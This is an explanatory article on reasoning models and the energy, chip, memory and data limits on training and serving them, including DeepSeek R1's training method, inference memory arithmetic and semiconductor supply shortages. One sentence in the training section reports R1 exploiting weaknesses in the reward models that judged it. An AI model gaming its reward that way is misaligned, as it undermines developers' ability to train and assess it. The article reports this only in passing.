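# Energy, chips and data as limits on building AI systems that reason

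## What is a reasoning model, and what does it need?

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it gives an answer. Since late 2024, the leading AI companies have built their strongest systems this way. The largest early gains were in mathematics, programming and science. Training and running these models is expensive and takes specialised chips, a lot of electricity and suitable training data, all of which have been scarce at times.

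### Fast and slow answers

Psychologists distinguish between quick, intuitive human thinking (System 1) and slow, methodical thinking (System 2), which Daniel Kahneman popularized as "fast" and "slow" thinking. *Just Like Your Brain, ChatGPT Solves Problems Better When It Slows Down* (Reese, 2023) applied this distinction to the chatbots of that time, which answered fast by default.

Psychologists use puzzles like this one. A notebook and a pen cost 130 cents together, and the notebook costs 100 cents more than the pen. What does the pen cost? The answer is 15 cents, but many people first think of 30, which is wrong because the notebook alone would then cost 130.

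A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a unit of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. If it answers the puzzle at once, it writes a single token, right or wrong. If it writes steps, the output might look like this:

> pen = x. notebook = x + 100. x + x + 100 = 130. 2x = 30. x = 15.

The worked answer is 27 tokens if every word, letter, number and symbol counts as one token (real models split text slightly differently). Adding a check at the end, "15 + 115 = 130.", makes it 33. The model does roughly the same amount of calculation for each token, and somewhat more as the text grows, because it has to keep the earlier tokens in memory. So the worked answer takes about thirty times as much calculation as the bare one, but each step is easier. By the last line, the model only has to halve 30.

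The gap is usually smaller in practice, since ordinary chat models also write out some of their working. *Symbolic or Numerical?* (2025) gave the same physics questions to two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek that were built on the same base. The reasoning model, R1, averaged 14,698 tokens, and the ordinary chat model, V3, averaged 4,035. *Token-Hungry, Yet Precise* (2025) found a thirteenfold gap on hard mathematics, but it compared small models from different companies, so some of that gap may not come from reasoning training. R1 averaged 1,388 tokens on grade-school math problems, but *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that nearly half of them could be cut without much loss of accuracy.

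The comparison with System 2 therefore works well as a description of effort, but less well as psychology. *Do Large Language Models reason like us?* found that models respond differently from people to strategic cues and have different biases. In *Reasoning on a Spectrum*, Ziabari, Ghazizadeh and colleagues (2025) object that people shift between the two modes as the situation demands, while models lean on step-by-step processing whatever the task. That objection was already too strong for R1, which uses under 100 tokens on 1 + 1 and more than 18,000 on the hardest competition problems, though it overthinks easy questions. The human tone of the written steps is also poor evidence of a human-like process. DeepSeek's engineers prepared examples in the first person because users liked them, and they warn that the style may inspire unwarranted trust.

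### How developers train one

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released an early version of a model called o1. Simon Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, traced the idea behind it to 2022, when users found that ordinary models did better if told to think step by step. OpenAI trained o1 to do this by default. On the 2024 AIME, a competition paper for strong American high-school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems and OpenAI's previous model, GPT-4o, solved 12%, according to *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024). OpenAI also reported that accuracy kept rising with more training and with more time spent on each answer, which is why the supply of chips and power matters for these models.

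OpenAI published little about the method. The fullest public account is DeepSeek's paper on its own model, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

Training begins with pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the text in a very large collection. DeepSeek's base model learned from 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books, including plenty of mathematics and computer code. The resulting model can continue a text plausibly but is unreliable on hard problems.

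In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model tries tasks and the training software adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. DeepSeek relied mostly on verifiable tasks, whose answers a program can check. It had about 26,000 mathematics questions, 17,000 programming problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles. It left out mathematical proofs because it had no dependable way to mark them.

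For each question the model writes 16 attempts. A checker gives an attempt 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if not. (A smaller matter, a reward for correct layout, is left aside here.) The software then compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the score of attempt $i$, and $A_i$, the "advantage", sets how strongly the update favours or discourages that attempt. Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct. The mean score is 0.25, each correct attempt gets an advantage of about +1.7, and each wrong one gets about −0.6. The update makes the text of the correct attempts more likely and that of the wrong ones less likely, within limits that stop the model from changing too much at once. If all 16 are correct or all 16 are wrong, the scores don't differ and the model learns nothing from the question. Useful tasks therefore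 have to be hard for the current model but not impossible, and a task that was useful early in training may stop being useful later.

DeepSeek first tried this without worked examples, in a version called R1-Zero. Its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew longer, although the reward did not directly depend on length. The template only required some reasoning before the answer, and longer reasoning evidently earned more reward. Reinforcement learning built on an ability that the base model already had in some form. DeepSeek notes that the pre-training data included a lot of written reasoning, so the base model could produce plausible attempts for the training to select from.

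R1-Zero's output was awkward to read and mixed English with Chinese. For the released R1, DeepSeek added a few thousand readable examples at the start of training and a later round that also rewarded helpfulness and safety. Verifiable rewards replaced human feedback only for R1's reasoning tasks, although the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes them as removing the need for the human feedback that earlier methods required. No program can mark an essay, so for general requests DeepSeek used other models to stand in for human judgement. It kept that part of the training short because R1 began to exploit those models' weaknesses.

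Inference means running the trained model to produce output. The model writes its steps and then its answer, and no checker verifies them.

A common rule puts training at six arithmetic operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) per token. DeepSeek's base model uses 37 billion parameters for each token, so pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. In 2025 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, cited an estimate of 6 × 10²³ operations for R1's second stage, reinforcement learning. That is roughly a fifth as much as pre-training, and it assumes about 2 trillion generated tokens. DeepSeek's training settings suggest fewer. R1-Zero's run had 10,400 steps of 512 attempts each, and even if every attempt had reached the maximum length, the total would be about 210 billion tokens, a tenth of the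 estimate. The released R1 had two rounds of its own, which add to the total, though probably not tenfold. Outsiders know much less about OpenAI's first reasoning models, for which Epoch AI assumed that reinforcement learning took anywhere from 1% to 30% as much computation as training the base model.

### Where the compute goes

Compute is the amount of calculation that a developer uses or has available. Developers use it for final training runs, experiments and inference. A final training run produces the model that the company releases. Experiments are the work leading up to that run, such as testing new ideas at small scale, generating artificial training data, and training full models that are never released. Inference is running a model, whether for users or for the company's own research.

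The most recent published estimate, in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026), is that OpenAI's 2025 compute was split roughly evenly between research and development and inference. In 2024, research and development had the larger share. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final runts took 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024. Their estimates for two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, are 22.6% and 12.3%. If OpenAI's 2024 ratio still held in 2025, about 5% of its compute went to final runs, 45% to experiments and 50% to inference. This is a rough combination of figures from two years, and nobody has published a direct measurement.

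The balance varies between companies. Epoch AI reconstructed the 2024 figures for OpenAI from press reports, and the remaining rows come from a companion breakdown, also by Epoch AI.

| Company and period | R&D compute | Inference compute | Inference share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 26% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 40% |
| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 21% |
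| Z.ai, January–June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 5% |

OpenAI's figures provide a partial check on the even split. Leaked accounts reported by TechSpot show a 2025 cost of revenue of $7.5 billion, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives the company's cloud computing bill that year as $16.3 billion. If the whole cost of revenue were inference, inference would be 46% of the bill. Some of that cost was surely something else, so inference may have been a little under half of the bill.

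These figures are all shares of spending, which only roughly tracks the amount of computation. Chips sit idle more often during experiments, either between runs or after a failed job, so a dollar spent on experiments buys less computation than a dollar spent on final training. Epoch AI earlier estimated that AI's electricity demand was split about equally among training, experiments and inference. OpenAI's spending looks quite different, with a far smaller share going to final training runs.

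### Chips and units

Nearly all this work happens on AI chips, which are processors designed to do enormous numbers of simple calculations at once. Nvidia's GPUs are the best known, and Google and Amazon design their own chips. The processor at the core of the chip, called the logic, does the arithmetic. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside it supply data fast enough to keep it working. A step called advanced packaging joins the two into one unit. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes the processors for almost every leading design and combines them with memory from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Any of these parts can run short while the others are plentiful.

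A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. The largest known training run as of mid-2026, for the model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate. FLOP per second, which is easily confused with FLOP, measures the speed of computation.

Chips differ in speed, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents, named after an Nvidia chip from 2022. One H100-equivalent is 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, a low-precision format common in AI. A single H100 running nonstop at that speed would take about 8,000 years to complete the Grok 4 training run.

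The industry now describes its largest data centres by the power they draw, in gigawatts (billions of watts). OpenAI's computing equipment had a capacity of 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, enough for about 1.5 million average American homes. Epoch AI's figures for the chips of that time work out at roughly 945,000 H100-equivalents per gigawatt, not counting the power for cooling. Newer chips do more work per watt, so a gigawatt provides more compute in 2026 than it did in 2023.

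### What "bottleneck" can mean

A batch of pancakes takes 2 eggs, 200 grams of flour and 300 millilitres of milk. A cook with 6 eggs, 2 kilograms of flour and 3 litres of milk has enough flour and milk for ten batches but can make only three, because the eggs run out. Eggs are the binding constraint, the input whose shortage sets total output. More flour wouldn't increase output, but 14 more eggs would raise it to ten batches. To make more than ten, the cook would need more of all three ingredients.

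Chip production works much like this, and Epoch AI describes it as growing only as fast as its slowest link. The analogy fits AI development as a whole less well, because developers can change how much of each input they need. For example, they can train a smaller model and let it write for longer, or find a method that needs less data.

People also use "bottleneck" for different kinds of shortage. Sometimes they mean a hard limit that money can't remove. For example, AI chips have become faster partly by using less precise numbers, down from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and there is little room left to reduce the precision further. More often the problem is delay. Finished chips can sit in a warehouse because the local grid can't yet power them, even where no physical or geological limit prevents building a new power station. In other cases the input is available to anyone who will pay for it. When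 AI companies bought up memory in 2025, it was still on sale, but prices also rose for makers of phones, cars and games consoles, and some buyers had to pay them or go without.

Arguments about AI's limits often confuse delays and high prices with absolute limits. One person says that electricity is the bottleneck because a new site must wait years for a connection. Another replies that the country could generate far more power than AI will need. Both can be right, since the first is talking about the next few years and the second about what is possible at all. If a company pays double for power to open a data centre a year early, that shows that power is expensive, and perhaps that waiting would have cost the company more.

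## Why does longer reasoning use so much memory and computing?

An AI chip can usually do arithmetic faster than its memory can supply the numbers. When a model writes a long answer, memory often limits its speed and much of the processor sits idle, so a faster processor with the same memory would hardly speed it up. When a model reads a long prompt, arithmetic is usually the limit instead. Long reasoning involves a lot of writing. Agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps using tools such as a web browser or a code editor, also do a lot of reading.

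### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

Inference has two stages. In the first stage, called prefill, the model reads the prompt. All the prompt's tokens are available from the start, so the chip can process them in parallel. In the second stage, called decode, the model writes one token at a time because each token depends on the ones before it. A reasoning model writes its intermediate steps during decode.

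To process a new token, the model draws on the earlier ones through an operation called attention. For each token, it computes keys, which help determine how much later tokens draw on it, and values, which hold the information those tokens take from it. The keys and values don't change afterwards, so the chip stores them in the KV cache, a working memory that grows with every token the model reads or writes. Without the cache, the model would have to process the entire text again for each new token.

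The processor is too small to hold a large model, so it has to fetch the weights (the model's parameters) repeatedly from high-bandwidth memory. During prefill, one reading of the weights serves thousands of prompt tokens. During decode, it serves only one token for each user, and the chip also has to fetch that user's whole KV cache. Prefill therefore involves far more arithmetic per byte moved than decode, so arithmetic usually limits prefill, while memory bandwidth (the rate at which memory delivers data) usually limits decode.

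Providers serve many users in one batch, so that reading the weights once produces a token for each user. Batching doesn't reduce cache reading, because each user has a separate cache.

### A trillion-parameter model on one rack

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works through an example. The model is Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released openly, and the machine is a rack of 72 linked Nvidia GB200 chips. Kimi has a trillion parameters but uses only about 32 billion of them for any one token. Different tokens need different parameters, so with a large batch the rack has to read nearly all of them at every step. At half a byte each, they come to 500 gigabytes. The rack's memory delivers 576 terabytes per second, so one reading takes

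$$\frac{500\ \text{GB}}{576{,}000\ \text{GB/s}} \approx 0.87\ \text{milliseconds (ms)}.$$

Suppose each user sends a prompt of 8,000 tokens and gets 1,000 tokens back. Decode then reads the weights 1,000 times, which takes 868 ms in total. Each user's cache averages about 265 megabytes, and reading it 1,000 times adds roughly 0.5 ms. With $B$ users in the batch, moving data during decode takes about $868 + 0.5B$ ms.

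The arithmetic for prefill takes about 1 ms per user. Reading the weights once takes 0.87 ms, so a single prompt of this length is enough to keep the processors busy.

For the arithmetic in decode, Epoch AI gives 0.3 ms per user in one place and 0.5 ms in another. A fresh calculation supports the lower figure. Each token takes 64 billion operations on the weights, two for each parameter in use. Kimi has 64 attention heads (units that each perform attention separately) in each of its 61 layers, and it compresses its keys and values into lists of 512 numbers. With an average of 8,500 tokens in the cache, attention takes

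$$2 \times (512 + 512) \times 8{,}500 \times 64 \times 61 \approx 68\ \text{billion operations}.$$

The rack does the weight arithmetic at 720 quadrillion operations per second and the attention arithmetic, which needs more precise numbers, at half that speed. Over 1,000 tokens, together they take 0.28 ms per user. For a batch of $B$ users, decode therefore takes about $0.3B$ ms of arithmetic and $868 + 0.5B$ ms of data movement, so data movement takes longer at every batch size.

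Providers can put the idle processors to use. In a technique called chunked prefill, the rack works on the next users' prompts while it writes answers for the current ones. If the overlap is perfect, a batch takes as long as the larger of the two totals:

$$t = \max(1.3B,\ 869 + 0.5B)\ \text{ms}$$

| Users in the batch | Arithmetic | Moving data | Output tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 130 ms | 919 ms | 109,000 |
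| 500 | 650 ms | 1,119 ms | 447,000 |
| 1,090 | 1,417 ms | 1,414 ms | 769,000 |
| 2,000 | 2,600 ms | 1,869 ms | 769,000 |

Arithmetic becomes the bottleneck at about 1,090 users. Beyond that, adding users leaves total output unchanged and makes everyone wait longer. (With the 0.5 ms figure, the bottleneck shifts to arithmetic at 869 users, and output levels off at 667,000 tokens per second.) Without the overlap, 1,090 users would get only 435,000 tokens per second in total.

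Real systems show a similar trade-off. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) summarises tests of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin system, which the industry group MLCommons published in November 2026. Going from five simultaneous requests to 1,536 raised total output from 804 to 48,929 tokens per second, but cut each user's speed from 161 tokens per second to 32. At the higher load, one request in ten took more than nine seconds to return its first token. The speed of 32 is also slightly below the minimum of 35 tokens per second that Epoch AI assumes users will accept.

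Speculative decoding is another way to get more tokens from each reading of the weights. A small draft model guesses the next several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass and keeps those that match its own predictions. Checking takes more arithmetic per reading, but this adds little time when the processors would otherwise be idle. Epoch AI estimates that speculative decoding triples the speed of decode at a given batch size. It doesn't speed up prefill, so the overall gain is between 1.6 and 2 times.

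Epoch AI's article gives both 610,000 and 640,000 tokens per second for the rack when it uses both techniques and treats attention more carefully, since attention doesn't overlap as neatly as the formula above assumes. Epoch AI then compared its model with 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, which seems to share K2.6's core design. The runs came from InferenceX, which SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* describes as an independent, reproducible benchmark. In the best fit, processors reached 65% of their rated speed, memory reached only 30% of its rated bandwidth, and each token had a fixed delay of 5 ms. The low memory figure also reflects the time chips spend exchanging data, which the model leaves out. At 30% of the rated bandwidth, reading the weights once takes 2.9 ms instead of 0.87 ms.

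Calibration lowers the estimate to 400,000 tokens per second. This figure is still an extrapolation, because the largest Kimi test used far less than a full rack.

### What a longer text costs

By the end of 2025, Nvidia had sold about 48,000 racks' worth of GB200 and GB300 Blackwell chips, roughly 40% of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that if these chips ran only Kimi and every answer was 1,000 tokens long, they could generate 20 billion tokens per second with 8,000-token prompts. That would fall to 6 billion with 25,000-token prompts and 500 million with 128,000-token prompts, each about as long as a novel.

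Most of this fortyfold drop comes from prefill. A prompt 16 times as long needs 16 times as much arithmetic on the weights. Attention needs about 256 times as much, because there are 16 times as many tokens and each attends to 16 times as many others.

Long reasoning often starts from a short prompt, which changes its costs. Suppose Kimi wrote answers as long as those of DeepSeek's two models on the physics questions described earlier (4,035 and 14,698 tokens), starting from very short prompts and with 1,000 users sharing each reading of the weights. The rack would move about 2.3 terabytes of data per user for the shorter answer and 10.7 for the longer one, or 4.7 times as much data for 3.6 times as many tokens. The data read for the weights grows in proportion to the answer's length, but the data read for the cache grows with the square of the length, thirteenfold here, because a longer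 answer has more steps and a larger cache to read at each one. On these numbers, and without speculative decoding, memory would limit the longer answer at any batch size.

Agents use a lot of both memory and computing because everything so far becomes the input to each new step. An agent might search a database, read the results, run a program and then read the error message. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, a post on Nvidia's blog (Koparkar, 2026), cites data from the model marketplace OpenRouter showing that agents use 15 times as many tokens as a simple chat request.

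The amount of computing depends heavily on how much of the input the model has to reprocess at each step. Suppose an agent works for 50 steps and adds 2,000 tokens at each. If it kept no cache between steps, it would process 2,000 tokens, then 4,000, then 6,000 and so on, for a total of 2.55 million. Keeping the cache would reduce that to the 100,000 new tokens.

Epoch AI's estimates leave out this saving. They treat every request as new, so the estimate for each 1,000 tokens of output includes all the computing needed to read the prompt. But SemiAnalysis reports "extremely high prefix reuse" in traffic from real agents, meaning that the model has already processed most of each prompt. The figure of 500 million tokens per second is therefore probably too low for agents whose caches are kept from one step to the next.

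At 128,000 tokens, a Kimi cache fills about 4 gigabytes, and it still occupies that space while the agent waits for a program to finish. Providers can move caches to cheaper, slower memory or to solid-state drives and fetch them back when the agent resumes. WEKA, which sells data storage, and the cloud company Nebius tested this with 512 simultaneous coding sessions on eight Nvidia chips, according to Nexithon Technologies. With only high-bandwidth memory available, 60% of the prefill work went on text that the system had processed earlier in the session. Adding shared solid-state storage raised output per chip 3.7 times. WEKA has an obvious interest in that result, but the result is consistent with the system having to repeat prefill when a cache is lost.

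### Measuring chips by the work they do

Operations per second are therefore a poor guide to how many users a chip can serve. H100-equivalents, the unit introduced earlier, measure only arithmetic. In November 2026 Epoch AI published an alternative, the Inference Performance Index. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) compares chips on memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. The index estimates how much of a fixed workload each chip could handle, in GB300-equivalents.

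Comparing chips by operations per second and comparing them by the index can give results that differ by a factor of ten. A GB300 does 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, but the index rates it at about 25 H100s on agents' workloads, according to Nexithon Technologies. The rating also depends on how chips are linked. The index gives GB300 chips in groups of 72 about 1.9 times the capacity of chips with the same processor design in groups of eight.

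Some of this advantage comes from memory capacity, as a rough calculation shows. Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory. Kimi's weights take up 500 gigabytes, which leaves room for 35 caches of 4 gigabytes each, or about four per chip. A rack of 72 GB300s has 20.7 terabytes and needs only one copy of the weights, which leaves room for about 5,000 caches, or 70 per chip. The newer rack can therefore hold about 16 times as many long sessions per chip, without counting the benefits of its faster memory and processors.

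Tests on actual hardware support this. AA-AgentPerf, a benchmark from the research firm Artificial Analysis, replays real coding sessions and measures how many agents a system can serve at an acceptable speed. Mujtaba (2026), in *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*, reports that the GB300 achieved a twentyfold gain on this benchmark over Hopper, the generation that includes the H100.

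Epoch AI has also applied the index to chip sales. According to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. Tracking only arithmetic would have missed much of the growth in what the chips could do.

### Is demand outgrowing supply?

In May, Epoch AI projected that the supply of tokens, for a fixed model and prompt length, would grow about 3.4-fold a year, the rate it used for arithmetic capacity. Memory bandwidth was growing faster, at 4.1-fold a year, but in the long run the slower of the two limits the supply of tokens. The faster growth in bandwidth also depends on the supply of high-bandwidth memory, which was very tight in late 2025.

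The 3.4 figure is close to the long-run average. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) finds that total AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. More recent growth has been slower. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) finds that the compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. For agents, the 4.6-fold rise more than offsets this slowdown, at least over the one year it covers.

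Demand seems to be growing much faster. In its May article, Epoch AI cites Google's statement that it served 1.2 billion tokens per second and an estimate by the newsletter Exponential View of about 5 billion across all providers. Both totals had been growing roughly tenfold a year. The compute needed to serve users rises roughly in step with use. Epoch AI co-founder Lennart Heim explains in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* that ten times as many people using AI ten times as heavily would need close to 100 times the compute.

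The totals alone don't show a shortage. Google's figure very likely counts prompts as well as answers, and Exponential View's may too. If prompts were 128 times as long as answers, only about 39 million of the 5 billion tokens would be output, and the Blackwell chips alone could generate 500 million output tokens at that prompt length.

Epoch AI also estimates what demand would be if software engineers everywhere used AI as heavily as those at the companies that use it most. Meta's employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, which Epoch AI converts to about a million output tokens per person per day. Some Apple engineers are reportedly allowed to spend up to $300 a day, which would buy 25 million output tokens from Kimi. If the 47% of the world's roughly 30 million software engineers who use AI daily matched these rates, they would use between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens per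 second. Epoch AI notes that the Blackwell chips would struggle to meet that demand if prompts were 128,000 tokens long. But its conversions for Meta and Apple assume 25,000-token prompts, and at that length the chips could generate 6 billion tokens per second, enough to meet even the highest estimate. That estimate also assumes that every engineer reaches Apple's spending limit.

The argument for a coming shortage rests mostly on growth rates. If demand grows tenfold a year and supply grows 3.4-fold, the ratio of demand to supply nearly triples every year, and a tenfold surplus would last only about two years. If supply grows 4.6-fold a year, the surplus would last about three years.

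The tenfold figure is uncertain, as Epoch AI acknowledges. Nobody outside the companies knows which models produce the tokens. If most of the growth comes from small models, it needs far less than ten times the computing. But prompts may be getting longer, which would increase the computing needed. Prices also changed over the period, and more efficient models can both attract new uses and let people switch to smaller models. Past growth in tokens is therefore an unreliable guide to demand for a large model at a fixed price.

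Some providers were already limiting use in the spring of 2026, despite the calculated worldwide surplus. This is probably partly because the calculation assumes every Blackwell chip serves users, whereas OpenAI, for one, uses about half its compute for research. The leading models may also cost more to run than Kimi. Epoch AI guesses from prices that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is significantly larger.

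## Which parts of the chip supply chain run short?

Since 2024, three parts of an AI chip have run short in turn: the packaging that joins its components, the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and the processor itself. Packaging capacity is the quickest to expand, and TSMC raised its own almost fivefold in two years. A new factory for processors or memory takes at least two years to build, so those shortages last longer.

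### From design to rack

Nvidia designs its newest AI chip, Rubin, and TSMC manufactures it. TSMC prints the circuits on thin discs of silicon called wafers, then cuts the wafers into individual processors. Rubin and the latest AI chips from Google and Amazon all use TSMC's 3-nanometre process, N3. TSMC has about 90% of the world's capacity for advanced processors, and its only competitors, Samsung and Intel, lag behind it technically.

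A 3-nanometre wafer goes through about 70 rounds of lithography, in which a machine projects a pattern of light onto a light-sensitive coating. About 20 of these rounds need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, according to Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, in the early 2026 podcast interview *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes EUV machines. Each machine fires a laser at droplets of tin, which give off light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, and extremely precise mirrors direct that light to the wafer. A machine weighs about 165 tons and costs $300 million to $400 million.

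The memory makers, SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States, build HBM by stacking several layers of DRAM, the ordinary working memory in phones and computers. Their factories also need EUV machines, though for fewer rounds per wafer.

TSMC's CoWoS packaging places the processor and memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, because conventional packaging can't fit enough connections between them. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC makes the processor about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships and packages it about 8 weeks before. An extra order therefore takes months to become a chip, even when factories have spare capacity.

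The finished chips go into racks of 72, along with general-purpose processors (CPUs) and the switches that connect them. In the Rubin generation, TSMC makes most of these other chips on N3 as well, which adds to the N3 capacity each rack requires. The rack also needs circuit boards, many of which come from China.

### Packaging, memory, then wafers

In late 2024 and early 2025, packaging was the main limit on chip production. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). TSMC doesn't publish that capacity, but industry estimates put it at 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, 35,000 to 40,000 at the end of 2024, and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025. As capacity grew, the four companies' share fell to 80% to 85%.

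Memory was the next part to run short. Nvidia's B300 carries 288 gigabytes of HBM, about twice as much as the older H200, and Google's newer chips also carry more than their predecessors. By the second half of 2025, the four companies were buying nearly all the HBM in the world, partly because US export controls had shut out Chinese buyers. Their spending on chip components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. HBM now makes up around two-thirds of the cost of an AI chip's components, up from half at the start of 2024.

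Advanced processors were easier to get in those two years. The four companies used about 11% of the world's leading-edge wafers, while most of the rest went into phones, PCs and networking equipment. An AI company that needed more wafers could outbid a phone maker instead of waiting for a new factory.

This became harder in 2026, when the main AI chip designers all moved to N3 at about the same time. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) estimated in March that AI would take just under 60% of N3 output that year and 86% in 2027. The estimate comes from SemiAnalysis, which sells research and data to the industry, and outsiders can't check the model behind it. But TrendForce's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026) also describes tight 3-nanometre supply, which it attributes partly to high-end phones and PCs not yet having moved to N2, TSMC's newer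 2-nanometre process.

Epoch AI estimates that AI chips used 11% of all 3- to 5-nanometre wafers in 2025. SemiAnalysis's figure of almost 60% for 2026 covers only N3 wafers and includes the CPUs and networking chips in AI systems, so the two percentages don't show how much AI's share grew. Wafer counts are a better guide. Epoch AI's figures imply about 400,000 wafers for AI chips in 2025. SemiAnalysis expects phones to use 437,000 N3 wafers in 2026. Phones are only part of the roughly 40% that doesn't go to AI, so AI must use at least 600,000. That total excludes Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which use an older process.

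Analysts disagree about whether packaging is still a problem. Chiam and colleagues describe it as "tight but easing", while TrendForce expects a severe shortage to ease only slightly by 2027, even though TSMC plans to expand CoWoS capacity by more than 60%. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) cites reports that limited packaging led analysts to cut their forecast of Google's 2026 chip production from four million to three million. These accounts are easier to reconcile if TSMC is sizing its packaging lines to match the wafers it expects to produce, as Chiam and colleagues say. Packaging would then stay fully booked, but adding more would not produce many more chips. Customers can also send some packaging work to other companies, such as Amkor and Intel, which is much harder to do with N3 wafers.

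### Why new supply takes years

Factories for processors and memory need cleanrooms because a single speck of dust can ruin a chip. Patel says the air in a cleanroom has to be replaced every three seconds. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026) puts construction of an advanced factory at two to four years, and sometimes longer. By comparison, Amazon has built a data centre in eight months.

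Until a new building is ready, manufacturers can only get more out of existing ones. TSMC's 3-nanometre lines ran at about 70% of capacity in early 2025 and have been near or above 100% since late that year. It exceeds 100% partly by running machines harder than planned and delaying maintenance. Micron bought a factory in Taiwan that had been making older kinds of chips.

EUV machines also take many months to build and deliver. ASML assembles and tests each one in the Netherlands, takes it apart, flies the pieces to the customer and reassembles it there. Its suppliers would also find it hard to expand. Patel guesses that fewer than a thousand people at the German company Zeiss make the mirrors, and their skills take a long time to learn.

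A finished factory may still produce few usable chips at first. The share that work is called the yield, and it was poor for the first version of N3. Memory makers now face a similar problem with HBM4, the generation that Rubin uses. Nvidia wants each connection to carry about 11 gigabits per second, and Chiam and colleagues report that manufacturers are struggling to reach that speed at acceptable yields. If fewer stacks pass testing, supply falls even if the factories process as many wafers.

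Chipmakers also have good reasons to be cautious about expanding. Early in the pandemic, carmakers cancelled chip orders because they expected a recession. When demand recovered, chipmakers had already committed their capacity to other customers, and the resulting shortage cost the car industry an estimated $210 billion in 2021. To make sure they got enough chips, buyers then ordered more than they needed. Chipmakers expanded to meet those orders and were left with too much capacity.

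Memory makers have been through many booms and busts. Bankruptcies and mergers have reduced the number of large producers from more than 20 in the 1990s to three. These three were losing money in 2023 and cut back on new factories, just as AI companies were starting to buy far more chips. CNAS finds that TSMC and the large memory makers invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022. Memory prices rose sharply only in 2025, and Patel expects no significant new factories until late 2027 or 2028.

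High prices don't necessarily lead to more HBM, either. Ordinary DRAM has become so expensive that it can be at least as profitable as HBM sold under existing contracts. Chiam and colleagues expect that AI chip companies will have to pay more in the next round of contracts if they want manufacturers to switch more wafers to HBM.

### What the manufacturers said in 2026

TSMC is now spending heavily. 张, in *台积电法说会*, gives a Chinese transcript of the company's earnings call in October 2026. TSMC confirmed that it would invest $60 billion to $64 billion that year and said it had nearly 20 factories under construction. It normally stops adding capacity to a process once it reaches its target, but it is making an exception for N3:

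| New N3 factory | Expected start of mass production |
|---|---|
| Tainan, Taiwan | First half of 2027 |
| Arizona, second factory | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Tainan, additional factory | First half of 2028 |
| Japan, second factory | 2028 |

TSMC is converting 5-nanometre equipment to make 3-nanometre chips. It also expects to more than double N2 capacity in 2027, which should help as phones and later AI chips move to that process.

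None of this guarantees an end to the shortage. In April, TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said that supply would not meet demand until 2027. By October, he was less willing to give a date. He said that the gap was still large and that he couldn't tell whether it would grow or shrink, because customers kept raising their forecasts (郑, 2026, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*).

ASML reported record third-quarter sales of €11.7 billion that month, but gave a similar warning that its planned capacity would fall short of demand in both 2027 and 2028 (Nordqvist, 2026, *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter*). Some customers were already interested in ordering machines for 2029 and 2030. The double ordering after the pandemic is a reason to treat these forecasts of demand with some caution. TSMC tries to guard against the same risk by sending its own staff to check on the construction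 and power supply of American data centres.

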